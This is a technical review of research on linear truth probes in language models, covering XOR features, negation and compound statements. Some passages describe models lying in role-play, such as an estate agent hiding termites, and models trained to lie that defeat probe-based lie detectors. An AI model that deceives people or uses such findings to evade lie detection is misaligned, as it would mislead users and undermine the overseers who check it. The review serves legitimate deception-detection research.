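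The last column is the XOR of the two before it. If a hidden state held only those two features, one linear probe could classify affirmative statements perfectly, and another with the opposite sign could do the same for negated ones. But no single linear probe could correctly classify more than 75% of an even mixture of the two.

Marks and Tegmark got high scores after training on affirmative and negated city statements together. In that training set, the underlying fact holds equally often in true and false statements, and "not" appears equally often in each, so both features cancel out of the mass-mean direction. To score well, the direction can only have picked up something that already depended on both the fact and the "not".

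Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for where models combine "not" with the word it negates. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each add support for "Italy" independently. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" doesn't support any particular animal by itself, so adding up the contributions of separate words isn't enough. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found that attention first copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, so that "not gas", for example, promotes "solid". They found evidence of this in more than 80% of their examples. The same attention steps also suppressed the negated word, but less strongly.

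The models' answers often didn't reflect the result. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 50.5% of the negated prompts, although inserting "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Attention in later layers promoted words associated with the negated concept, and accuracy rose to 67.8% when Zhou and colleagues disabled that attention.

### XORs with no apparent use

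Combining two features is useful to a model for handling negation. In 2024, Sam Marks tested whether LLaMA-2-13B also contains XORs that are not useful to it. Marks expected that it would not, and ran the experiments to refute a researcher who had suggested otherwise while discussing Farquhar and colleagues' CCS results.

The test used 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements, along with their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true. All eight combinations occurred, from "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." to "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Marks trained linear probes on the layer-14 hidden states at the full stop, using 80% of the texts for training and the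 other 20% for testing.

Truth is the XOR of the underlying fact and "not", so the XOR of truth and "not" gives back the underlying fact. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no obvious meaning. It is true of affirmative statements by Alice and negated statements by Bob, and it is hard to see how that would help a model predict text. A probe could still read it, and in every case Marks checked, the XOR probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate.

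In a second version, Marks subtracted the average state of the negated statements from the state of each negated statement, and did the same for the affirmative ones. This makes it impossible for a linear probe to detect "not", but a probe could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not", so the XOR had its own direction. Marks got similar results after moving the names to the end of the text, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

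In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" seems to depend on something the model learned. Marks tested whether a large network might instead scramble its inputs so thoroughly that some direction matches any XOR by chance. The test shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same numbers. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since a given word still enters the network as the same vector each time, but they could no longer detect truth. The probe for the XOR did no better than the 75% baseline.

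One weakness of the control is that some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, probably because of how Marks split a small data set. If half the statements about India are true but more of the true ones land in the training set, the test set has more false ones, and a probe that has learned "India means true" does worse than guessing. At least one preliminary attempt to replicate the result also failed. A researcher tried the "Alice" test on a different, unreleased model, with positive and negative Amazon reviews in place of true and false statements. Probes could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%.

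### Why truth probes should then fail

If every XOR were as prominent as the features it combines, linear probes would not transfer. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A on texts in which B is always false. In those texts, "A" and "A XOR B" always have the same value, so training would not favor either one. In texts where B is true, they have opposite values.

The effect depends on how strongly the hidden state represents the XOR. Write true as 1 and false as −1, and let the state be $(a,\,b,\,kx)$, where $x$ is the XOR and $k$ is its strength relative to A. When B is false, the true cases of A have the state $(1,-1,k)$ and the false ones $(-1,-1,-k)$. Logistic regression finds the direction between them, $(1,0,k)$. When B is true, the states become $(1,1,-k)$ and $(-1,1,k)$, and their scores are $1-k^2$ and $-(1-k^2)$. The probe still ranks them correctly if $k$ is below 1, but the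 gap is smaller than in training, where the scores were $\pm(1+k^2)$. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each entry gives these accuracies:

| Strength of the XOR, $k$ | Accuracy when B is false, as in training | Accuracy when B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.2 | 99.9% | 28.7% |

A stronger XOR improves the probe's in-domain score but ruins its transfer. The same problem would arise for any feature that stays constant in the training data, even one unrelated to truth. To avoid this, a researcher would have to vary the topic, speaker, language and everything else the model represents.

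In practice, probes often do transfer. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, which suggests that the XOR of "Alice" and truth is weak. Probes transferred less well from affirmative to negated statements. This also fits the table, because the XOR of "negated" and truth is whether the underlying fact holds, which we would expect the model to represent strongly.

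The layout of the hidden states also suggests that XORs are weaker than basic features. In a principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, "not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. This weakness would explain how XORs can be readable while probes still transfer. It doesn't explain why a useless XOR would be present at all, or why it would be weak.

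Marks's preferred guess, held with little confidence, was that XORs are a by-product of useful computation. Some of the many features a model tracks will correlate slightly with combinations of A and B, and a probe can add up these weak correlations. Another suggested source is attention. Each attention head has a fixed total weight to divide among tokens, so a head that carries information about both A and B may transmit A a little more weakly when B is present. Suppose A contributes 1 on its own but 0.9 alongside B, while another part of the hidden state holds A at full strength. The two values then differ by 0.1 when A and B are both true and by 0 otherwise. A probe that multiplies this difference by ten can read "A and B" and use it to construct the XOR.

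### Computation in superposition

Later theory makes the by-product explanation more precise. It starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its hidden states have entries. The features' directions are nearly at right angles, so they interfere little when only a few are active at once. In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) ask how a network could also compute with such features, using the test problem of making the AND of every pair readable after a single layer. With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses far fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of features and averaging over the neurons that two features share. Once every AND is readable, so is every XOR, as $a+b-2c$, where $c$ is the AND of $a$ and $b$.

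Hänni and colleagues then prove that a layer with random weights also makes all the ANDs readable, if it is wide enough and few features are active at once. A small version with weights of 1 and −1 shows why:

| $(a, b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
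| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR, although nobody designed any of the neurons to compute it. In a real layer, each neuron also receives input from other features, which acts as noise. The probe reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so a layer four times as wide has about half the error. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's XORs, and they warn that a probe may find a concept that the rest of the network never uses.

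The same arithmetic may explain why probes still transfer. A probe needs weights of ½, ½ and −½ to read A from the three neurons above, and the squares of these weights add up to 0.75. It needs weights of 0, 1 and 1 to read the XOR, and their squares add up to 2. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the basic feature when both fit the training data. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found a larger imbalance in a one-layer network trained on the all-pairs problem, with 100 inputs of which three were active at a time. In a simplified description of the trained network, the squared weights add up to about 46 for a basic feature and 267 for an XOR.

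Newgas's network also suggests how XORs of unrelated features could arise. Every neuron contributed to every AND, because averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. If a language model shares neurons between unrelated tasks in this way, a linear probe can also read combinations of features from different tasks. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the network often did little more than add $a$ and $b$, which no longer yields XOR.

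This theory fits the strong XOR probes and their limited effect on transfer, but not the shuffled-weights control. If random layers were enough, Marks should have found the XOR in the shuffled model as well. The proof assumes that features are either on or off, few are on at once, and the layer is very wide. It doesn't cover how well a shuffled transformer carries information about "Alice" and "not" to the full stop. In a quick experiment in response to Marks, random ten-layer networks made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Training might supply that redundancy, but nobody has shown that it does in LLaMA-2-13B. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a forum version of Newgas's study, says there is no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

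Marks also worried that a model that held every XOR would contain far more features than anyone had supposed. Ten features have 45 pairwise XORs but 1,013 XORs of two or more features, and the second number roughly doubles with each feature added. The theory eases this worry, because the error in Newgas's network grows quickly with the number of inputs to a combination, which suggests that XORs of many features soon become too weak to read. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, a network that computes $m'$ features needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters. This bound applies when a network has to produce particular combinations and not others. It can't apply to every combination a probe might read, because the all-pairs construction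 uses fewer neurons.

### XORs that a model uses

A model can also rely on an XOR-like feature. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends only on whether their polarities match. If affirmative is 1 and negative is −1, the product of the two polarities is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, which is the opposite of their XOR.

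Doan and colleagues searched for a small part of the hidden state, 64 dimensions, that holds this product. They copied only that part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. When they did this at the end of the claim, it changed as expected in 99.9% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 99.8% in Phi-4 Mini. The results were almost as good at the point where the models answer, but the separate polarities were much harder to find there. In Qwen3-8B, the score for the claim's own polarity fell from 88.1% at the end of the claim to 13.3% at the answer. A probe's arithmetic can't explain this pattern, because the combination still affects the answer when its parts are much harder to find.

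It is less certain what the 64 dimensions represent. When the two sentences describe the same event, "the polarities agree" and "the answer is true" always coincide, so the experiment can't show which of them the dimensions represent. Doan and colleagues also copied from prompts in which the events differed. If the dimensions represented agreement in general, copying the same agreement value should have left the answer unchanged, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The models may compute agreement only when the events match, or they may represent it differently when the events differ.

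Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity in brain recordings, and one way they test for it is to train a decoder under one condition and apply it under another. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes the simplest case, in which the neural activity for four stimuli forms a square. A decoder trained to tell red circles from red triangles then also works on blue ones. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, activity at first encoded all the available variables and became simpler as the animals learned which combination predicted the outcome. Over the same period, decoders for a rewarded XOR generalised better across conditions. But a signal for the expected reward or the planned movement could have produced the same change, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate these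 from the XOR.

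## What happens when a statement is negated?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but changes few of its words, so a probe that detects truth should reverse its answer too. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes often failed to do this on LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, they used small neural networks as probes instead of linear ones. They trained the probes on mostly affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training, with and without "not".

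| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, with some negations in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, with some negations in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect, for example, the property "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false, so it would also be right about half the time. A score of 37% is worse than that, so the probes were probably responding to something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as the link between a subject and its usual attribute.

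Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect. For the test on negated facts, the training data included the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies. But it also included about 16,000 affirmative statements, so a probe could fail to account for negation and still classify most of the training data correctly.

CCS, which uses no labels, failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of statements and their negations. CCS looks for a property that only one member of each pair has, and containing "not" is such a property. At layer 60, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average state to keep the probes from detecting "not", but the probes had a hidden layer and could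 detect differences that don't show in the averages.

They concluded that the probes had learned features that correlate with truth only in data like the training set, and that there was still no lie detector for language models. They doubted that better training data would be enough, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is already clear to them. They left open whether models have beliefs.

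### A direction that flips

Training on both polarities worked for Marks and Tegmark, but it left the cause of the failure unclear. A model might have one truth direction for all statements, or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that models represent truth along two directions. A general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for every statement. A polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated statements it runs the opposite way, from true to false.

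They studied LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at layer 12, with statements on six topics and a negated version of each. Their model of the hidden state $h_{ij}$ for statement $j$ in data set $i$ is

$$h_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average state in the data set, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 if the data set is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The fitted $t_G$ and $t_P$ minimize the squared error between the two sides.

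The product $\tau_{ij}p_i$ is 1 when the claim without "not" is true, so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The product therefore represents the underlying fact, which is the XOR of truth and "not" up to a change of sign. So $t_P$ does not mark whether a statement contains "not". Each data set contains either only affirmative or only negated statements, so $\mu_i$ absorbs any constant shift that "not" causes.

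To see how the model works, let $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,1)$, and subtract $\mu_i$. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so its state is

$$1\cdot(1,0)+1\cdot 1\cdot(0,1)=(1,1)$$

"Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so its state is

$$-1\cdot(1,0)+(-1)\cdot(-1)\cdot(0,1)=(-1,1)$$

Adding "not" reverses the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two entries apart, because they always agree in its training data. It finds the direction $t_A=t_G+t_P$, here $(1,1)$:

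| Statement | State | Score along $t_G$ | Score along $t_P$ | Score along $t_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy. (false) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Italy. (true) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The affirmative probe gives both negated statements a score of zero, so it can only guess. But this depends on $t_G$ and $t_P$ having the same length. The corresponding direction for negated statements is $t_N=t_G-t_P$, and

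$$t_A\cdot t_N=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer, this is negative and the affirmative probe gets negated statements backwards. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers. With $t_G$ kept at length 1, the scores are:

| Length of $t_P$ | True affirmative | True negated | False negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 3 | inverted |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | guessing |
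| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | correct |

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an inversion in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, an axis fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, so if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

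### How accurate is the general direction?

Bürger and colleagues trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Along $t_G$, they classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. Along $t_P$, accuracy was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones.

These tests used the average state of each test set to place the threshold, which isn't possible for a single new statement. A classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) is designed to address this. It combines a statement's score along $t_G$ with its score along a separate direction that, unlike $t_G$, marks whether the statement contains "not", so affirmative and negated statements can have different thresholds. It also multiplies the $t_G$ score by the square root of the number of tokens, because the scores shrink in longer statements. That correction is based on a noisy fit to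 one data set.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| "Larger" comparisons | 98% | 90% | not given |
| "Smaller" comparisons | 97% | 87% | not given |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On unfamiliar topics, logistic regression did as well as TTPD when both were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The two-direction model explains why balanced training works, but it doesn't improve accuracy there. TTPD did better on even less familiar material. On number comparisons, logistic regression varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for "larger" and 13 for "smaller".

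The role-play test is the most relevant to lie detection. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. Each of the 26 scenarios also has a version in which the model has no reason to lie. The model wrote four replies to each version, and Bürger sorted them by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clearly truthful replies and less clear cases. The 95% is the accuracy on the clear cases in the first version of Bürger and colleagues' paper, but the figure in the final abstract is 94%.

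A classifier could do well here by detecting the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had one. The best test is the honest replies the model gave despite an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 90% of these correctly on average, but there were only six.

### From layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues measured $t_G$ and $t_P$ at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later version of the model that Bürger and colleagues used. They also trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). They transferred well only in later layers.

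To find out why, they measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. They isolated this variance by averaging the states of true and false statements separately within each data set, then subtracting the data set's overall average from each.

| Layer | Share explained by $t_P$ | Share explained by $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
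| 16 | falling | larger than $t_P$'s |

The variance along a direction grows with the square of its length, so at layer 7 $t_P$ was roughly twice as long as $t_G$. In the toy model, this difference in length inverts an affirmative probe's classifications of negated statements, as Poulis and colleagues observed. At layer 12 the two lengths were about equal, and in the toy model the probe then performs at chance on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative probes fail on negated statements at this layer.

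Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but it is more accurate to say that they detect whether the claim without "not" holds. A model would have this information if it had connected Paris with France but had not yet taken the "not" into account. Polarity alone can't explain the probes' results, because their training statements were all affirmative, and a probe that detected only "not" would have scored 0.5 on them.

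Marks and Tegmark had earlier seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In plots of its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and negated statements separated along the same axis in the opposite direction. By layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. The equation for $t_A\cdot t_N$ predicts this sequence if $t_P$ starts out longer than $t_G$ and ends up shorter. The sequence also fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that a model represents "close association" before anything as general as truth.

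Other research also suggests that models process "not" in the middle layers, where Zhou and colleagues traced the attention steps. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced sensitivity to negation to attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to "not" in template sentences but slightly more sensitive in more natural text. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes in the middle layers of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters could tell with perfect accuracy whether a sentence was negated. Most of these probes also worked across languages. None of these studies tracked $t_G$, so they don't show whether processing "not" creates a general truth direction.

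### A lasting structure or a passing stage?

Bürger and colleagues call the two-dimensional structure universal because they found it in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They used principal component analysis to count the directions. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the truth-related variance. With negated statements added, it took two components to explain more than 60%. These two components were close to $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.93.

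Poulis and colleagues object that the structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues looked at one layer per model, chosen by the ratio of separation to spread that Bao and colleagues also used. Because this ratio measures separation within each data set, it can favour a layer where true and false statements separate clearly in both affirmative and negated form, but along different axes. For the chat version of LLaMA2-13B, Bürger and colleagues chose layer 14 this way, only two layers after the point where Marks and Tegmark saw the axes at right angles in the base model.

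The evidence suggests that $t_P$ dominates only temporarily in Llama-3.1-8B. It is weaker for models in general, because the variance shares come from that model alone and the timing seems to differ between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $t_P$ was still the stronger direction halfway through the network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that at layer 15, the main direction of difference between true and false statements of mixed polarity had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. Bao and colleagues also found differences between models when they tested transfer to negated statements in eight of them.

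A model may retain the underlying fact even as the fact's share of variance falls. Marks's experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" showed that linear probes can read features that account for very little variance. A probe might therefore still read the underlying fact in late layers, where $t_P$ is weak. The two views are compatible if $t_P$ is present in many layers but prominent only in the early and middle ones.

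$t_G$ also appears to remain available deep in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it at layer 49 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and it perfectly separated true from false within both affirmative and negated statements. But the study didn't compare its strength with that of $t_P$.

The late-layer failures in LLaMA-30B are harder to reconcile with this account. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of 60, by which point a general direction should have formed. Their probes were more flexible than linear ones and were trained on few negations, which may explain the failures. The last layers may also be a poor place to look, since their states mainly serve to predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann also read the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, but this is a less likely cause because the choice made little difference in their initial tests.

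Two directions may also be too few. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_G$ and $t_P$ left about a third of the truth-related variance unexplained. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to topic-specific features, which is why they gave every topic equal weight in training. They found that true and false number comparisons separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Yet in LLaMA-2-13B, a probe trained on "larger" statements misclassified most "smaller" statements, so number comparisons may have their own direction along which true and false swap sides.

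### One feature or a mixture?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$ because polarity never varies in its training data. The direction $t_G$ could itself be a mixture for a similar reason. In an online discussion of the paper, Kretschmar asked whether $t_G$ is a feature the model uses or a combination of other features, such as the XOR of "true" and "in French". All the training statements were in English, so the fit could not have separated truth from this XOR. The XOR would change sign on French statements, and if it were strong enough, $t_G$ would fail on them as $t_A$ fails on negations.

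One of the paper's authors replied that they couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. The author added that $t_G$ still worked on unfamiliar topics, on other kinds of statement, in the role-play scenarios, and when a sentence ended in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. These results suggest that $t_G$ doesn't depend strongly on the features that changed in those tests, but they don't show that it is a single feature.

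Results from Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that the truth direction depends partly on the kind of fact. On one data set of factual statements, a single axis had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a full linear probe. When *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* mixed these statements with items from TruthfulQA, the single-axis AUROC fell to 0.638, while the full probe reached 0.841. The full probe can combine several directions, so most of the information remained, but no single axis captured it well. All these statements were affirmative, so polarity doesn't explain the gap. The gap may be smaller in larger models, which have learned more of the facts.

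The question matters for lie detection because a detector has to work in situations its training data didn't cover, such as role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. It tested eight existing probes on them, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same persona. The paper calls for training data in which truth varies independently of related concepts. Adding negated statements does this for polarity.

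Lies that a model has learned through training are also hard to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two kinds of probe and two other detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The most accurate detector on those models, at 82%, used their written reasoning instead of their hidden states, though Cooney notes that the method of verifying the models' beliefs favoured this detector.

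## Are "and" and "or" statements represented as well as their parts?

Probes trained on "and" statements classify new ones almost perfectly, and probes trained only on single facts transfer to them fairly well. Probes often do worse on "or" statements. But a probe can score well on either form by adding up the truth values of the parts, so a high score doesn't show that the model represents whether the whole statement is true.

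### How researchers build compound statements

Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of statements about cities using the templates "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …". They wrote 1,500 statements of each kind. Each part is independently true 71% of the time in "and" statements and 29% of the time in "or" statements.

Bürger and colleagues extended this to six topics, with 500 statements of each form per topic. They built their "and" statements by the same method, but used it for "or" statements only on the topic of general scientific facts. On the other five topics, both halves of an "or" statement describe the same subject, as in "Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam", so at most one half can be true.

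These choices affect how well a probe can do by reading only the last part of each statement and ignoring the first:

| Data set | Both parts true | One part true | Neither true | Accuracy from the last part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 50% | 41% | 9% | 79% |
| "Or", independent parts | 9% | 41% | 50% | 79% |
| "Or", one subject | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Such a probe is wrong on the 21% of "and" statements whose last part is true and first part is false, so its accuracy is 79%. Its AUROC is also 0.79 on these statements, and 0.75 on the one-subject "or" statements. A probe therefore has to score well above these values, not just above 50%, to show that the hidden state contains information about both parts.

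### From single facts to compound statements

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's "and" statements about cities. From the early to middle layers, these probes separated true from false almost perfectly in new "and" statements. Probes trained only on single city facts also transferred well to "and" statements at layer 25.

In Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "and" statements separated in later layers than true and false simple statements did. They suggest that the model builds up gradually from surface features to more abstract ones. A simpler explanation is that the first part ends many tokens before the full stop, and attention has to carry information about it there before a probe can read it. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that the model combines the two parts.

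Accuracy was lower when Bürger and colleagues tested whether whole classifiers, including their thresholds, transfer to compound statements. Using LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, they trained the classifiers on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics, then tested them on "and" and "or" statements from the same topics.

| Classifier | Simple statements, unfamiliar topics | Compound statements, familiar topics |
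|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 94% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 95% | 70% |
| CCS | 82% | 70% |

The compound statements covered familiar topics, so the drop in accuracy comes from their form or length. No classifier did better than a probe that used only the last part of the statement, with a well-chosen threshold. Yet Bürger and colleagues also report that the general truth direction separates true from false compound statements effectively as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a threshold that suits simple statements but not compound ones.

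Adding compound statements to the training data improved the separation only slightly and didn't add a third important component to the two that Bürger and colleagues had found for affirmative and negated statements. When they removed the general and polarity-sensitive directions from the training states, a new direction fitted to simple statements no longer transferred to "and" or "or" statements. Adding "and" statements to the training data restored transfer to both, so the two forms must share some information beyond those two directions. That information could be a truth value for the whole statement, but a count of the true parts would fit the results just as well.

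Bao and colleagues compared "and" and "or" statements topic by topic at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on compound statements about the same facts, so the test measured transfer to a new form rather than to new facts. All four probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic for both forms. However, they did notably worse on "or" than on "and" for three topics: the classes of animals, the symbols of chemical elements and the meanings of Spanish words. There was no such gap for cities, inventors or general facts.

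Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" statements may be harder for the model to interpret. Their criterion for success is lenient here, because even a probe that used only one part of a statement would score far above 0.5. They also found that transfer to both "and" and "or" statements was better in generally more capable models, across eight models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### Compound statements without labels

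One researcher tested CCS, which needs no labels, on compound answers to TruthfulQA questions. The prompts gave a few worked examples, then asked whether the correct answer to a question was "both" of two answers, or one "or" the other. The test used Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B and compared CCS with logistic regression, which had labels, and with probes that had random weights. The accuracies below are for probes trained and tested on the same form:

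| Model and method | Simple | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, logistic regression | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 2, CCS | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 2, random probe | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Llama 3, logistic regression | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3, CCS | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| Llama 3, random probe | 65% | 57% | 55% |

The random probes probably score above 50% because evaluations of CCS keep the better of the two possible labellings.

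Probes trained with labels classified compound answers as accurately as simple ones in both models, so the information was available, but CCS did not reliably find it. In Llama 2, CCS probes trained on simple answers were 75% accurate on "and" answers, compared with 62% for probes trained on "and" answers directly. Training on "and" answers seems to have led CCS to some other property that differed within each pair.

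In Llama 3, CCS was about 75% accurate on both simple and "and" answers and about 60% accurate on "or" answers, whichever form of answer it was trained on. These results come from only six training runs but varied little between them.

The researcher proposed, but didn't test, adding two terms to the CCS loss so that a probe has to treat compounds consistently:

$$\big[p(A \text{ and } B)-p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2, \qquad \big[p(A \text{ or } B)-p(A)-p(B)+p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2$$

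If the probe gave A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.8, these terms would push it towards 0.72 for "A and B" and 0.98 for "A or B". This would enforce part of the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like representation. But the formulas assume that A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question usually aren't. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a city being in each of two countries, the "or" statement should have a probability of 1, because the city can't be in both. The second term would push the probe towards 0.75 instead.

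### What would a high score prove?

Suppose again that the hidden state holds only the separate truth values of the two parts, $a$ and $b$, each 1 for true and 0 for false. A probe trained on single facts might then score a compound statement by the sum $a+b$. The four possible combinations score 0, 1, 1 and 2. If they are equally common, the results are:

| Measure | "And" | "Or" | "Exactly one of" |
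|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

For both "and" and "or" statements, the sum of the parts' truth values ranks every true statement above every false one of the same form, because more true parts can only make the whole statement more likely to be true. A probe can therefore reach a perfect AUROC on each form without computing whether the whole statement is true. Bao and colleagues measured AUROC separately for each form, so their transfer results are compatible with a probe that only adds up the parts.

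Accuracy is a stricter measure if the threshold stays fixed. A threshold that works for "and" reduces accuracy on "or" to 50%, and vice versa. The average over the two forms is then 75%, the same as TTPD's accuracy on compound statements. The match may be a coincidence, but the example shows how a probe with a good direction could still misclassify a quarter of the statements.

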